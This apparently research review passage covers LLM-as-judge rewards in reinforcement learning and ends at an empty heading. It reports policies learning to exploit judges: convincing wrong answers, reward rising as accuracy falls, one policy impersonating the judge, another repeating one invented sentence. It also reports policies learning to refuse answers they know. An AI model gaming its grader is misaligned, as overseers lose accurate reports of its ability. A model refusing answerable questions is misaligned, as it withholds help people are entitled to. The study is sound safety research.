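Qwen3 4B could solve 93% of these problems without seeing the policy's answer. But as a judge it accepted most of the wrong answers, despite an instruction to solve the problem independently. Even after Zhou added a stronger instruction to recompute the solution and reject the answer when uncertain, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after self-play.

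The remedy was to have the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's answer, which it could still see, and to pass the policy's answer only if the two matched. False accepts fell to 1.2%. A judge using Meta's Llama model improved similarly, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well for the Qwen judge on the full test set, with the judge accepting about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

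Zhou explains the result by anchoring, meaning that the answer on display pulls the judge's own solution towards it. If the judge reaches its answer independently and requires an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. That gives an upper limit, the independence bound:

false-accept rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy,

where the judge's accuracy is measured on the problems that the policy got wrong. For a judge that solves 93% of them, the limit is 7%. The observed rate was lower because two solvers can both be wrong without giving the same wrong number.

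A false-accept rate of 71.9% is far above this limit, so the judge cannot have reached its verdicts by solving the problems independently and checking for an exact match. Zhou calculates from the excess of 0.65 that at least about 1.2 bits of information per problem passed from the policy's answer into the judge's solution. This calculation assumes that the judge solved each problem and then compared answers, as prompted.

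That assumption is open to doubt. The scoring judge could write at most 256 tokens and was asked only for two scores and an explanation. In a later test, the judge that solved problems without seeing the policy's answer had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning switched on. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the judge room to calculate. A cleaner comparison would give both judges the same token limit and reasoning setting, and change only when they commit to an answer.

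Writing an answer first helps only a judge that can usually get the answer right. A judge that solves 30% of problems could still accept wrong answers on up to 70% of them, and if it accepted only exact matches to its own answer, it would also reject many right ones. Zhou found such a threshold in a programming experiment that involved no training. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, a judge chose among them, and unit tests measured how many of the chosen programs worked. The table shows how far the judge's pass rate exceeded the true one.

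| Judge | Gap when scoring the program directly | Gap when writing its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59 points | 64 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 38 points | 23 points |

The small judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and its verdicts got worse when it compared programs with them. A 14B judge, with a gap of 22.5 points, did no better than the 8B one, so even a fairly capable judge approved many faulty programs.

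Krumdick and colleagues found the same dependence on ability when they gave judges their own answers as references. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts in paired comparisons rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong.

Zhou then used the blind-solving judge to supply the training labels in the Qwen experiment. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This more reliable judge kept the policy from learning to get wrong answers accepted, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics barely changed.

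### Why a panel does not remove the problem

Zhou tested whether judges from other companies would catch what the Qwen judge missed. Zhou gave them the same policy's answers from before and after self-play, without any further training. The figures below come from the run with the least inflation.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
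| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The policy trained only on the first judge's verdicts, but every judge accepted a larger share of its wrong answers after training. Even when judges from three model families had to agree, 55% of the wrong answers passed, barely fewer than the Llama judge accepted alone. Across all three runs, an average of 65% passed this joint check.

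Suppose half of all wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Each judge then has a false-accept rate of 50%. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. They would actually do so 36.5% of the time, because the same convincing answers tend to fool all of them. If training then makes every wrong answer look convincing, all three would accept 73% of them.

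More generally, Zhou proves that if every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, the same is true of any panel whose voting rule never changes from accept to reject when one more judge votes yes. Majority voting and unanimity both meet this condition. The proof doesn't cover debate, in which a second model can point out the error, or judges that solve the problem themselves.

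The measured rates fit this account, but they also show that shared errors are only part of the problem. Before self-play, three unrelated judges with the rates in the table would have unanimously accepted 24% of wrong answers, while the actual judges unanimously accepted 44%. After self-play, the figures were 47% and 55%. By then each judge accepted so many wrong answers that even unrelated judges would have made a poor panel.

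Using the panel as the training judge increased the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by a Qwen3 14B judge that wasn't used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

Models from different developers share errors even when nobody has trained them to fool a judge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers measured how much more models agreed than their accuracy alone would predict. When they compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers, they found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

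Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Across all nine judges, models whose errors resembled the judge's got higher marks than their accuracy explained. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate. This is a correlation, because the researchers had no way to make a model less similar to the judge while keeping its ability the same.

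Some models give the same wrong answers surprisingly often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known link between them, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such overlaps cost a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

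9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors are matters of interpretation, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

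Choosing judges from different families does reduce the correlation, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are their false-accept rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each checker accepts 25% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 13.0% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 brings this down to 11.1%, while halving each checker's error rate brings it down to 5.5%.

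Those two correlations are Gorbett and colleagues' averages for pairs within a family and pairs across families. The rate of shared false accepts was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. When the checkers were fitted another way, the rate was slightly higher across families. The checkers were simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Judgments taken from the models' written output had a higher rate of shared false accepts, but their errors were no more strongly correlated.

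*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of task. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Filtering a model's answers through a judge from another family usually improved accuracy the most. However, these answers had not been optimised to pass a judge. In Zhou's experiment, a policy that trained against a judge from another family still ended with a gap of 40 points, which was smaller than when it trained on its own verdicts but still too large to be safe.

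### Where the gap is small or absent

The gap depends heavily on how often the policy is wrong. When Zhou let the same Qwen model reason before answering, its accuracy was 83.6% and the gap after self-play was much smaller.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before self-play | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
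| 8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B, mathematics, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B, questions about common misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The gap can be small even when the judge misses many errors. In the third row, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after self-play, but the policy gave far fewer wrong answers. If a developer moved that policy to harder problems, the gap could widen without any change in the judge. In the last row, the judge's false rejects outnumbered its false accepts, so its pass rate was below the true accuracy.

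Inflation also varied between runs. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, as both policy and judge, changing only the random seed between runs. In three runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, it ended at 60% and 64%, and the judge accepted no more wrong answers than before. Many more answers were cut off for length in the three inflated runs, but the Qwen policy's convincing errors had become shorter, so answer length alone can't explain both results.

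When a blind-solving Qwen judge supplied the labels instead, false accepts stayed near 0.5% in all three of Zhou's Gemma runs. One run used a seed that had shown no inflation with the ordinary judge, so only the other two test whether the remedy prevents inflation. The method also requires answers that a program can match exactly, so it works for mathematics problems but not for summaries or advice.

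## Which of a judge's errors spread to new questions

A developer trains a policy on a few thousand questions and then releases it to answer millions of others. A judge's error spreads to those new questions if the policy learns a general habit from it, as Zhou's policy did when it learned to lay out faulty sums tidily. If the policy only memorises a wrong answer that the judge accepted, the damage is limited to that training question.

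### Random and systematic errors

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. It calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, and systematic if it depends on another property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword.

With random errors, a wrong answer earns the judge's false-accept rate on average, and a right answer earns one minus its false-reject rate. Under GRPO, the policy learns only from the difference between the two:

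J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate.

A judge that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. Right answers still get more reward on average than wrong ones, but the gap is 60% of what a perfect judge would give. At J = 0 the policy learns nothing from the judge, and below zero it learns to prefer wrong answers.

Reward models also tolerate random errors well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took human labels with seven grades of preference, replaced some of them with random ones, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the result. They then scored the model on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs where random guessing is right about 50% of the time.

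| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

With half the labels random, the reward model lost less than nine points. The researchers also tested what they call systematic noise, moving each selected label one grade up or down on a coin flip, and the score barely changed. Those errors had no consistent direction, so they could cancel out, whereas errors from a judge's blind spot don't cancel out in this way.

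The experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used labels with more realistic mistakes. In 2023, a team at OpenAI trained large models on labels from much smaller ones and measured how much of the possible improvement survived:

share recovered = (student − labeller) / (student trained on true labels − labeller),

where each term is a model's accuracy. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its labeller was about as capable as GPT-2. The result was much poorer for reward modelling. Students mainly copied the errors that were easy to imitate.

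The team warned that its set-up might understate how much models copy mistakes. A large model may never have learned the features needed to imitate a small model's mistakes, but a future model will probably represent human behaviour well enough to imitate human mistakes. A policy might also easily imitate a judge with similar pretraining.

### An experiment with an option to abstain

Yue and Vance used 814 training runs to test which parts of a judge's behaviour carry over to new questions. Their two policies, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". The judge's verdict served directly as the reward, with no reward model. An accepted answer received 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer. In each run,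 they trained a policy on 750 questions for 120 steps of GRPO, then tested it on about 750 others.

Five open models of roughly the policies' size served as reference-free judges. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers set the threshold for acceptance. At the default of 0.5, the main judge, Qwen3.5 9B, accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer nearly everything. The researchers therefore tried higher thresholds. At the strictest, the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At a milder one, called the matched threshold, it accepted as many answers as the answer key marked correct.

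### Verdicts that stay on the training questions

Yue and Vance measured a judge's effect on the policy trained with it as how often that judge accepted the policy's wrong answers minus how often the other judges accepted them. The difference was 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

They also built a grader whose errors had no pattern to learn. It always accepted a fixed 35% of all wrong question-and-answer pairs, picked by a hash function, which turns a given text into the same arbitrary number every time. After the policies were trained, the grader accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers on training questions but only 35–36% on new ones, which is the chance rate. Although the grader's errors were consistent, nothing in a new question showed which wrong answers would pass.

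The policies memorised accepted wrong answers through repeated training on the same questions. In separate runs, the researchers varied how often each question came up, with the number of training steps fixed. The first repeat raised the share of wrong training answers that the judge accepted by 12 percentage points, and by the fifth time a question came up, the rise was 24–28 points. A hundred extra steps without more repeats added at most 3 points.

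The 9% figure understates how much a policy inherits from its judge, because the comparison removes errors all the judges share. When the researchers compared the judges with graders that made random errors, 26% of the effect carried over. Features of the question or the form of the answer explained half to two thirds of the shared part.

Correct verdicts don't spread much either, although a judge that knows the answers might be expected to teach a policy which of its own answers to trust. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the untrained one. The rule samples 32 answers to every question and abstains on the questions where they agree least, matching the trained policy's abstention rate. They scored both from 0 to 100 by true reward, which is the training reward computed with ground truth in place of the judge. Policies trained with the answer key scored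 0.8 points below the rule. Those trained with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, a much stronger judge, scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge saw a reference answer scored 1.0 above it, but neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The grader's knowledge led to about one extra corrected answer per hundred new questions. A reward can only select among answers the policy already produces, and the grader isn't available when the policy answers a new question. Training mostly taught the policy to do in one attempt what it could already do by sampling 32 answers and comparing them.

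### How twelve verdicts removed a category

Before training, Llama answered "Rome" all 32 times when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire. After training with the Qwen judge at its strictest threshold, it said "I don't know" in all six runs. It also stopped giving the capitals of the Ottoman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam, though it still gave those of Kazakhstan and the United States.

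The 750 training questions included 17 about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. The researchers also wrote a test with 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 of the former states before training, but refused to give 98% of those capitals afterward.

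The judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it scored the answer 0.96 and the threshold was 0.98. On another set of questions, the judge could answer 67–81% of the questions whose right answers it rejected. Most of these false rejections therefore came from the strict threshold, which made the judge repeatedly reject right answers to one kind of question because it was slightly less confident about them.

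Strictness alone explains part of the loss. When the researchers graded with the answer key but rejected right answers at random until the policy abstained as often as it did with a judge, Llama refused to name 50% of the capitals of former states that it had known, and Qwen refused 19%. With the four judges they tested at the strictest threshold, Llama refused 89–98% and Qwen 53–82%.

To isolate the twelve verdicts, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of rejections copied from the Mistral judge, then changed only the entries for the twelve correct answers about former states.

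| Right answers rejected, out of twelve | Capitals Llama then refused | Capitals Qwen then refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of two runs, which sometimes differed widely. When none of the twelve were rejected, one Llama run refused 9% of the capitals and the other refused 54%. But every run with all twelve rejected refused more than any run with none rejected.

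The effect was clearer with a more lenient grader. The researchers copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the matched threshold and again changed only the twelve verdicts. Averaged over three runs each, Llama refused to answer 5% of the questions about capitals of former states when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them. It abstained on 8% and 6% of ordinary test questions, respectively, so a developer watching the overall abstention rate would not have noticed the problem.

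Policies also needed a contrast between rejected and accepted answers to similar questions. They stopped answering questions about the capitals of former states when the grader rejected those answers but accepted most other capitals. Another grader rejected whole kinds of question but none about capitals, and its policies abstained on about two thirds of ordinary test questions but at most 2% of those about former-state capitals. Unlike memorising wrong answers, learning this contrast did not depend on repetition. On a different dataset, policies that saw each question once learned the judge's rejections about as strongly as those that saw it five times.

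The refusals extended beyond questions about former states. In an earlier test, policies trained with the strict Qwen judge also refused to name the capitals of many little-known present-day places. On 2,569 new questions, Llama policies trained with the judges refused 83% of the "In what country is X?" questions that the untrained model had answered correctly in nearly every sample. The rate was 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

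### How the policy goes further than its judge

At its strictest threshold, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of its correct answers about present-day capitals. After training with that judge, Llama refused to answer 89% of the former-state questions but only 5% of the present-day ones. More generally, Llama refused 62–95% of the former-state questions where its own judge would have accepted its answer.

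The reward scheme may explain why a difference of degree in the judge becomes near-total refusal in the policy. If the policy can recognise the kind of question but can't tell which individual answers the judge will reject, answering earns, on average, the judge's acceptance rate for that kind of question, while "I don't know" always earns 0.5. With the OLMo judge, right answers about former states earned 0.16 on average, so abstaining was better, while those about present-day states earned 0.54, so answering was slightly better.

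This arithmetic gives the right direction here but doesn't fully explain the results. At the matched threshold, the Qwen judge accepted 70% of Llama's right answers about former states in the test, yet its policies still refused 42% of those questions. That judge had rejected six of the twelve in training, exactly the break-even rate, and refusal rates in separate runs ranged from 10% to 68%. Yue and Vance also report that a rule based only on expected reward failed to predict the differences between judges. In seven of eight comparisons, the Qwen policy refused fewer former-state capitals than its judge rejected.

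The policy still had the knowledge to answer questions it refused. When the researchers blocked "I don't know" and similar phrases during generation, Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused, and Qwen for 90%. These answers were usually the same as before training. Across all test questions, policies trained with the strict Qwen judge and forced to answer were only 1.8 points less accurate than the untrained models.

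Users would still have had a worse model. On PopQA, the dataset behind the capitals test, training with the strict Qwen judge lowered Llama's true reward from 80.7 to 69.0. Training at the matched threshold left it about the same, at 81.0, even though the policy had stopped giving two fifths of the capitals it knew. That loss didn't show in the aggregate figures because the judges mostly moved refusals from one kind of question to another. Across all three datasets, policies trained with the judges at the strictest threshold withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections and the same abstention rate.

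### Why five judges voted the same way

Voting among judges from different developers did not repair this. Yue and Vance had five such judges vote and set the judges' thresholds so that the majority accepted 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The panel rejected eleven of the twelve training answers for Qwen and ten for Llama. After training, the Qwen policy refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused to name 95%.

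When one judge rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. The panel separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but its strict threshold still made it reject many right answers, nearly the same ones its members rejected. A looser panel, which accepted as many wrong answers as single judges do at a middle threshold, would have rejected only two and four of the twelve. The researchers did not train a policy with the looser panel, so the failure was shown only for the strict one.

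Errors from an answer key can also spread to new questions. On NQ-open, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google, matching answers against short reference strings rejected 37–39% of the answers that a more careful audit judged correct. These false rejections occurred on all kinds of questions, and the policies learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to everything. Those four had also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

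### Errors in the form of an answer

The form of an answer can spread to new questions as easily as a rule about a kind of question, because the policy can use the same form on any question. The researchers measured this spread using graders whose errors they had designed. They divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| What the grader does | Share of the effect that reaches new questions |
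|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers picked by a hash function | 1% |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of the questions of each kind | 4% |
| Rejects right answers mainly on eight kinds of question | 77–87% |
| Accepts most wrong answers of five words or more | 67% |

Right answers that a strict judge rejected fell between these extremes, at 17–27%, probably because its rejections only partly followed a pattern. The designed graders show that a false accept can spread as well as a false reject if it depends on something the policy can see. Yue and Vance tested whether false rejects generally spread more than false accepts and found no clear difference.

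In an extreme case, a small policy, IBM's Granite model trained without a KL penalty, answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. This happened in one of three runs.

A judge's preference about form can also help by accident. With the OLMo judge, Llama began answering NQ-open questions in full sentences, and about a third of its answers to questions it had previously gotten wrong were now correct. The researchers read fourteen of these correct answers. Most plainly corrected a year or a place, though a few had passed the audit on a lenient reading.

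### Letting the policy's own answers supply the reward

If a judge contributes little knowledge and may introduce a blind spot, a developer could train without one. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. When at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". The method needed 24,000 short samples for a training set, whereas a run with a judge could call the judge up to 30,720 times.

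Across the six combinations of policy and dataset, the policies trained this way earned 0.2 points less true reward than those trained with the answer key, give or take about one point. They refused to name 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they could previously answer correctly. Some of the loss returned under a stricter vote, because the policies are less confident about these capitals than about others. When all 32 samples had to agree, they refused 24% and 59%, respectively.

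The vote works only if agreement is a reliable enough sign that an answer is right. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Qwen was overconfident, and its answers were right half the time only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. Requiring 20 samples to agree rewarded many wrong answers, and the policy finished 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Raising the requirement to 27 closed the gap, but a developer would need some ground truth to know to do this. Even with 100 labelled questions, estimates of the break-even point in this case ranged from 15 to 31.

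The votes also came from the untrained model and stayed fixed. Other projects take the vote among the current policy's answers, so the reward changes as the policy does. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

Policies trained with better graders still scored higher. Those trained with Sonnet scored 2.0 points more than those trained on their own votes, and those whose judge saw the reference answer scored 3.1 more. Both kept the capitals. But when the researchers made the reference-answer judge as strict as the others, the policies trained with it also refused more of the answers it rejected.

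### How far these results reach

The main experiments used policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters, answers of a few words, and no separate reward model. In a pipeline with a reward model, that model would generalise from the judge's labels, and the policy would generalise from the model's scores. A pattern in the judge's errors could weaken or grow at either step, and Yue and Vance did not measure this. Their policies could also answer "I don't know" for half a point, so after a run of false rejects they could stop answering a whole category of questions, which a policy that must always answer cannot do.

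Without the KL penalty, the policies changed 22–94% of their answers to new questions, and in two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell from 75% to 39%. So the finding that refused knowledge survives is specific to this training recipe. In another 446 runs with three smaller policies, blind spots still spread, but more weakly.

The researchers tried to extend the test to open-ended requests, some of them harmful. The judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't cluster in any category, so the researchers had no blind spot to trace and didn't train a policy. Both lost categories come from the same dataset, and most comparisons use two to six runs.

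### When errors act like noise

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the structure of errors matters more than their frequency. In one study they cite, a Qwen policy trained with the reward reversed on 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. A Llama policy trained the same way collapsed when the reward was reversed on 30% of questions, so tolerance for random errors varies between models.

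Some researchers say that systematic errors act much like noise if the policy can't exploit them to earn more reward. For example, a set of unit tests that passed some incorrect programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed performance on new problems by only 0.2. In another study, researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were.

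The capitals experiment appeared after the review's search ended in September 2026, and it doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. A false reject doesn't reward a wrong answer, but the policy can still learn to avoid questions where false rejects are common. The review mentions a related case in which a checker rejected answers in English and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

Gupta and Joshi also give what looks like a minimum accuracy for judges. Judges that were 81% accurate or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while those that were 92% accurate or more improved it. These figures come from a single experiment in *VerifyBench*, by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025). They trained one policy, Qwen2.5 3B, on mathematics with GRPO, using different judges' verdicts directly as the reward. They had measured each judge's accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 right and 1,000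 wrong answers.

| Judge | Accuracy with a reference answer | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 94.8% | not reported |

The experiment included no judge that scored between 81% and 92%, so the turning point could lie anywhere in that range. Both scores come from judges that could see the correct answer. The judge that scored 92% scored only 74% without it, so a developer can't apply the threshold to a reference-free judge. Yan and colleagues are more cautious than the review, writing that weaker judges "may even degrade the model's capability".

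Gupta and Joshi include this result in their discussion of errors that the policy can't exploit, but Yan and colleagues did not test for reward hacking and attributed the harm to bias in the rewards. Random errors also seem unlikely to explain the harm. Half the answers in the test set were right and half were wrong, so J equals twice the accuracy minus one, which is 0.62 for the judge with 81% accuracy. Random errors at that rate should slow a policy's learning without reversing it. If that judge did make the policy worse, either its errors followed a pattern or it was much less accurate on the policy's answers than on the test set.

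## What further training does with the errors a judge accepts

Over hundreds of training steps, even a small difference in how the judge treats two kinds of answer can build up. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this happens under GRPO. If the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

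−η · (J / s) · p² · (1 − p)²,

where η sets the size of the training steps, s is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is, as before, one minus the judge's false-accept and false-reject rates. Only J can be negative, so its sign sets the direction. Given enough training, wrong answers die out whenever J is above zero, however noisy the judge, and take over whenever it is below. When the researchers corrupted the rewards of a small Qwen policy that was learning to write Python, its accuracy on new problems rose or fell with the sign of J, as predicted.

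Random false accepts can therefore be very common and still do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising the false-accept rate from 5% to 50% while holding false rejects at 5% lowered a policy's best unit-test score only from 0.892 to 0.878. The lowest score in the experiment, 0.781, came when both rates were 50%, which makes J zero. All these runs used the same random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

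The unit tests that developers use in practice also let some faulty programs through, and these errors aren't random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tracked such programs during training. Their share of the policy's output didn't grow in any of three groups of runs, and it fell slightly in one. On average, the tests were still more likely to pass correct programs than faulty ones, so J was above zero and the theory predicts no growth.

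### Why reward can keep rising while accuracy falls

A judge with a blind spot accepts some wrong answers far more often than others. J therefore depends on which wrong answers the policy currently gives, and training changes which ones it gives.

Suppose 50% of a policy's answers to a question are right, 40% are clumsily wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of the clumsily wrong ones and 95% of the convincingly wrong ones. The table gives the mix of answers at the optimum of the standard objective for several values of β. A lower β means a weaker KL penalty, so the policy optimises harder.

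| | Right | Convincingly wrong | Clumsily wrong | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| β = 0.2 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.90 | about 0 |
| β = 0.05 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| β = 0.02 | 29% | 71% | 0% | 0.94 | −0.05 |

At first, right answers and convincing errors both score above average, so both become more common, clumsy errors become rarer, and accuracy rises. But the clumsy errors were the ones the judge could catch, so J shrinks as they disappear. After that, the only errors left are convincing ones, which the judge accepts slightly more often than right answers, so accuracy falls while the reward slowly rises. If the judge accepted convincing errors exactly as often as right answers, accuracy would level off at 83% instead of falling.

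Researchers call the falling stretch over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime where raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it by using a large reward model in place of human raters and optimising policies against smaller proxy models trained on its labels. The policies' scores from the large model rose and then fell, while their scores from the proxy models kept rising. Larger proxy models gave better results, a larger policy over-optimised about as much as a smaller one, and a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar curve in policies trained on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

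The same rise and fall appears with a language model as the judge. As a baseline for their debate method, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini policy on competition-style mathematics, using a smaller Gemini model's verdicts directly as the reward. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. A policy rewarded by an answer key peaked at 77.3%. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the judged policy's answers contained commentary that impersonated another participant, such as the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Without an answer key, a developer would have seen only the rising reward and could not have known when to stop training.

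### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested what determines how quickly and how far a policy learns to exploit its judge. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K's grade-school math problems against eight judges, in 42 runs across 12 policy-judge pairings. The judges worked without reference answers. Each replied only yes or no, and its calibrated probability of saying yes was the reward. Training used no separate reward model and no KL penalty.

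Average accuracy on 200 new problems did not rise by more than four percentage points in any pairing at any check during training. The judges' acceptance of the same answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. The table shows six of these pairings and two control runs in which an answer key supplied the reward.

| Source of the reward | Policy | Accuracy, start to step 150 | Judge's acceptance, start to step 150 |
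|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Answer key | 0.5B | 33% → 32% | – |
| Answer key | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | – |

On a larger set of 500 problems, training with the answer key raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy could have learned from a better reward. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which Wang could not distinguish from zero. Its failure to improve under the judges is therefore not evidence against them, but its collapse under the weakest judge is, because nothing similar happened with the answer key.

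In 11 of the 12 pairings, the answers that the policy sampled during training became more accurate for a while. Wang tested the 1.5B policy under the 3B judge on new problems after 50 steps. Its random samples were 23 points more accurate than before, but its single most likely answer had improved by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. The policy was mostly just giving its most likely answer more often. Early training with the answer key had the same effect, so a developer can't take a rise in sampled accuracy as a sign that the policy is learning new mathematics or that it is exploiting the judge.

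An error the judge accepts can be as simple as a mistake in addition. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge, the strongest in the study, scored the answer 0.82 and accepted it.

Wang and an AI assistant read 220 answers that the judges had accepted but that were counted as wrong. The first mistake was a faulty plan, such as a missing step, in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Five turned out to be correct. The accepted wrong answers were not longer than the rejected ones, and in most pairings they were shorter, so a simple preference for longer answers doesn't explain why the judges accepted them.

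### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

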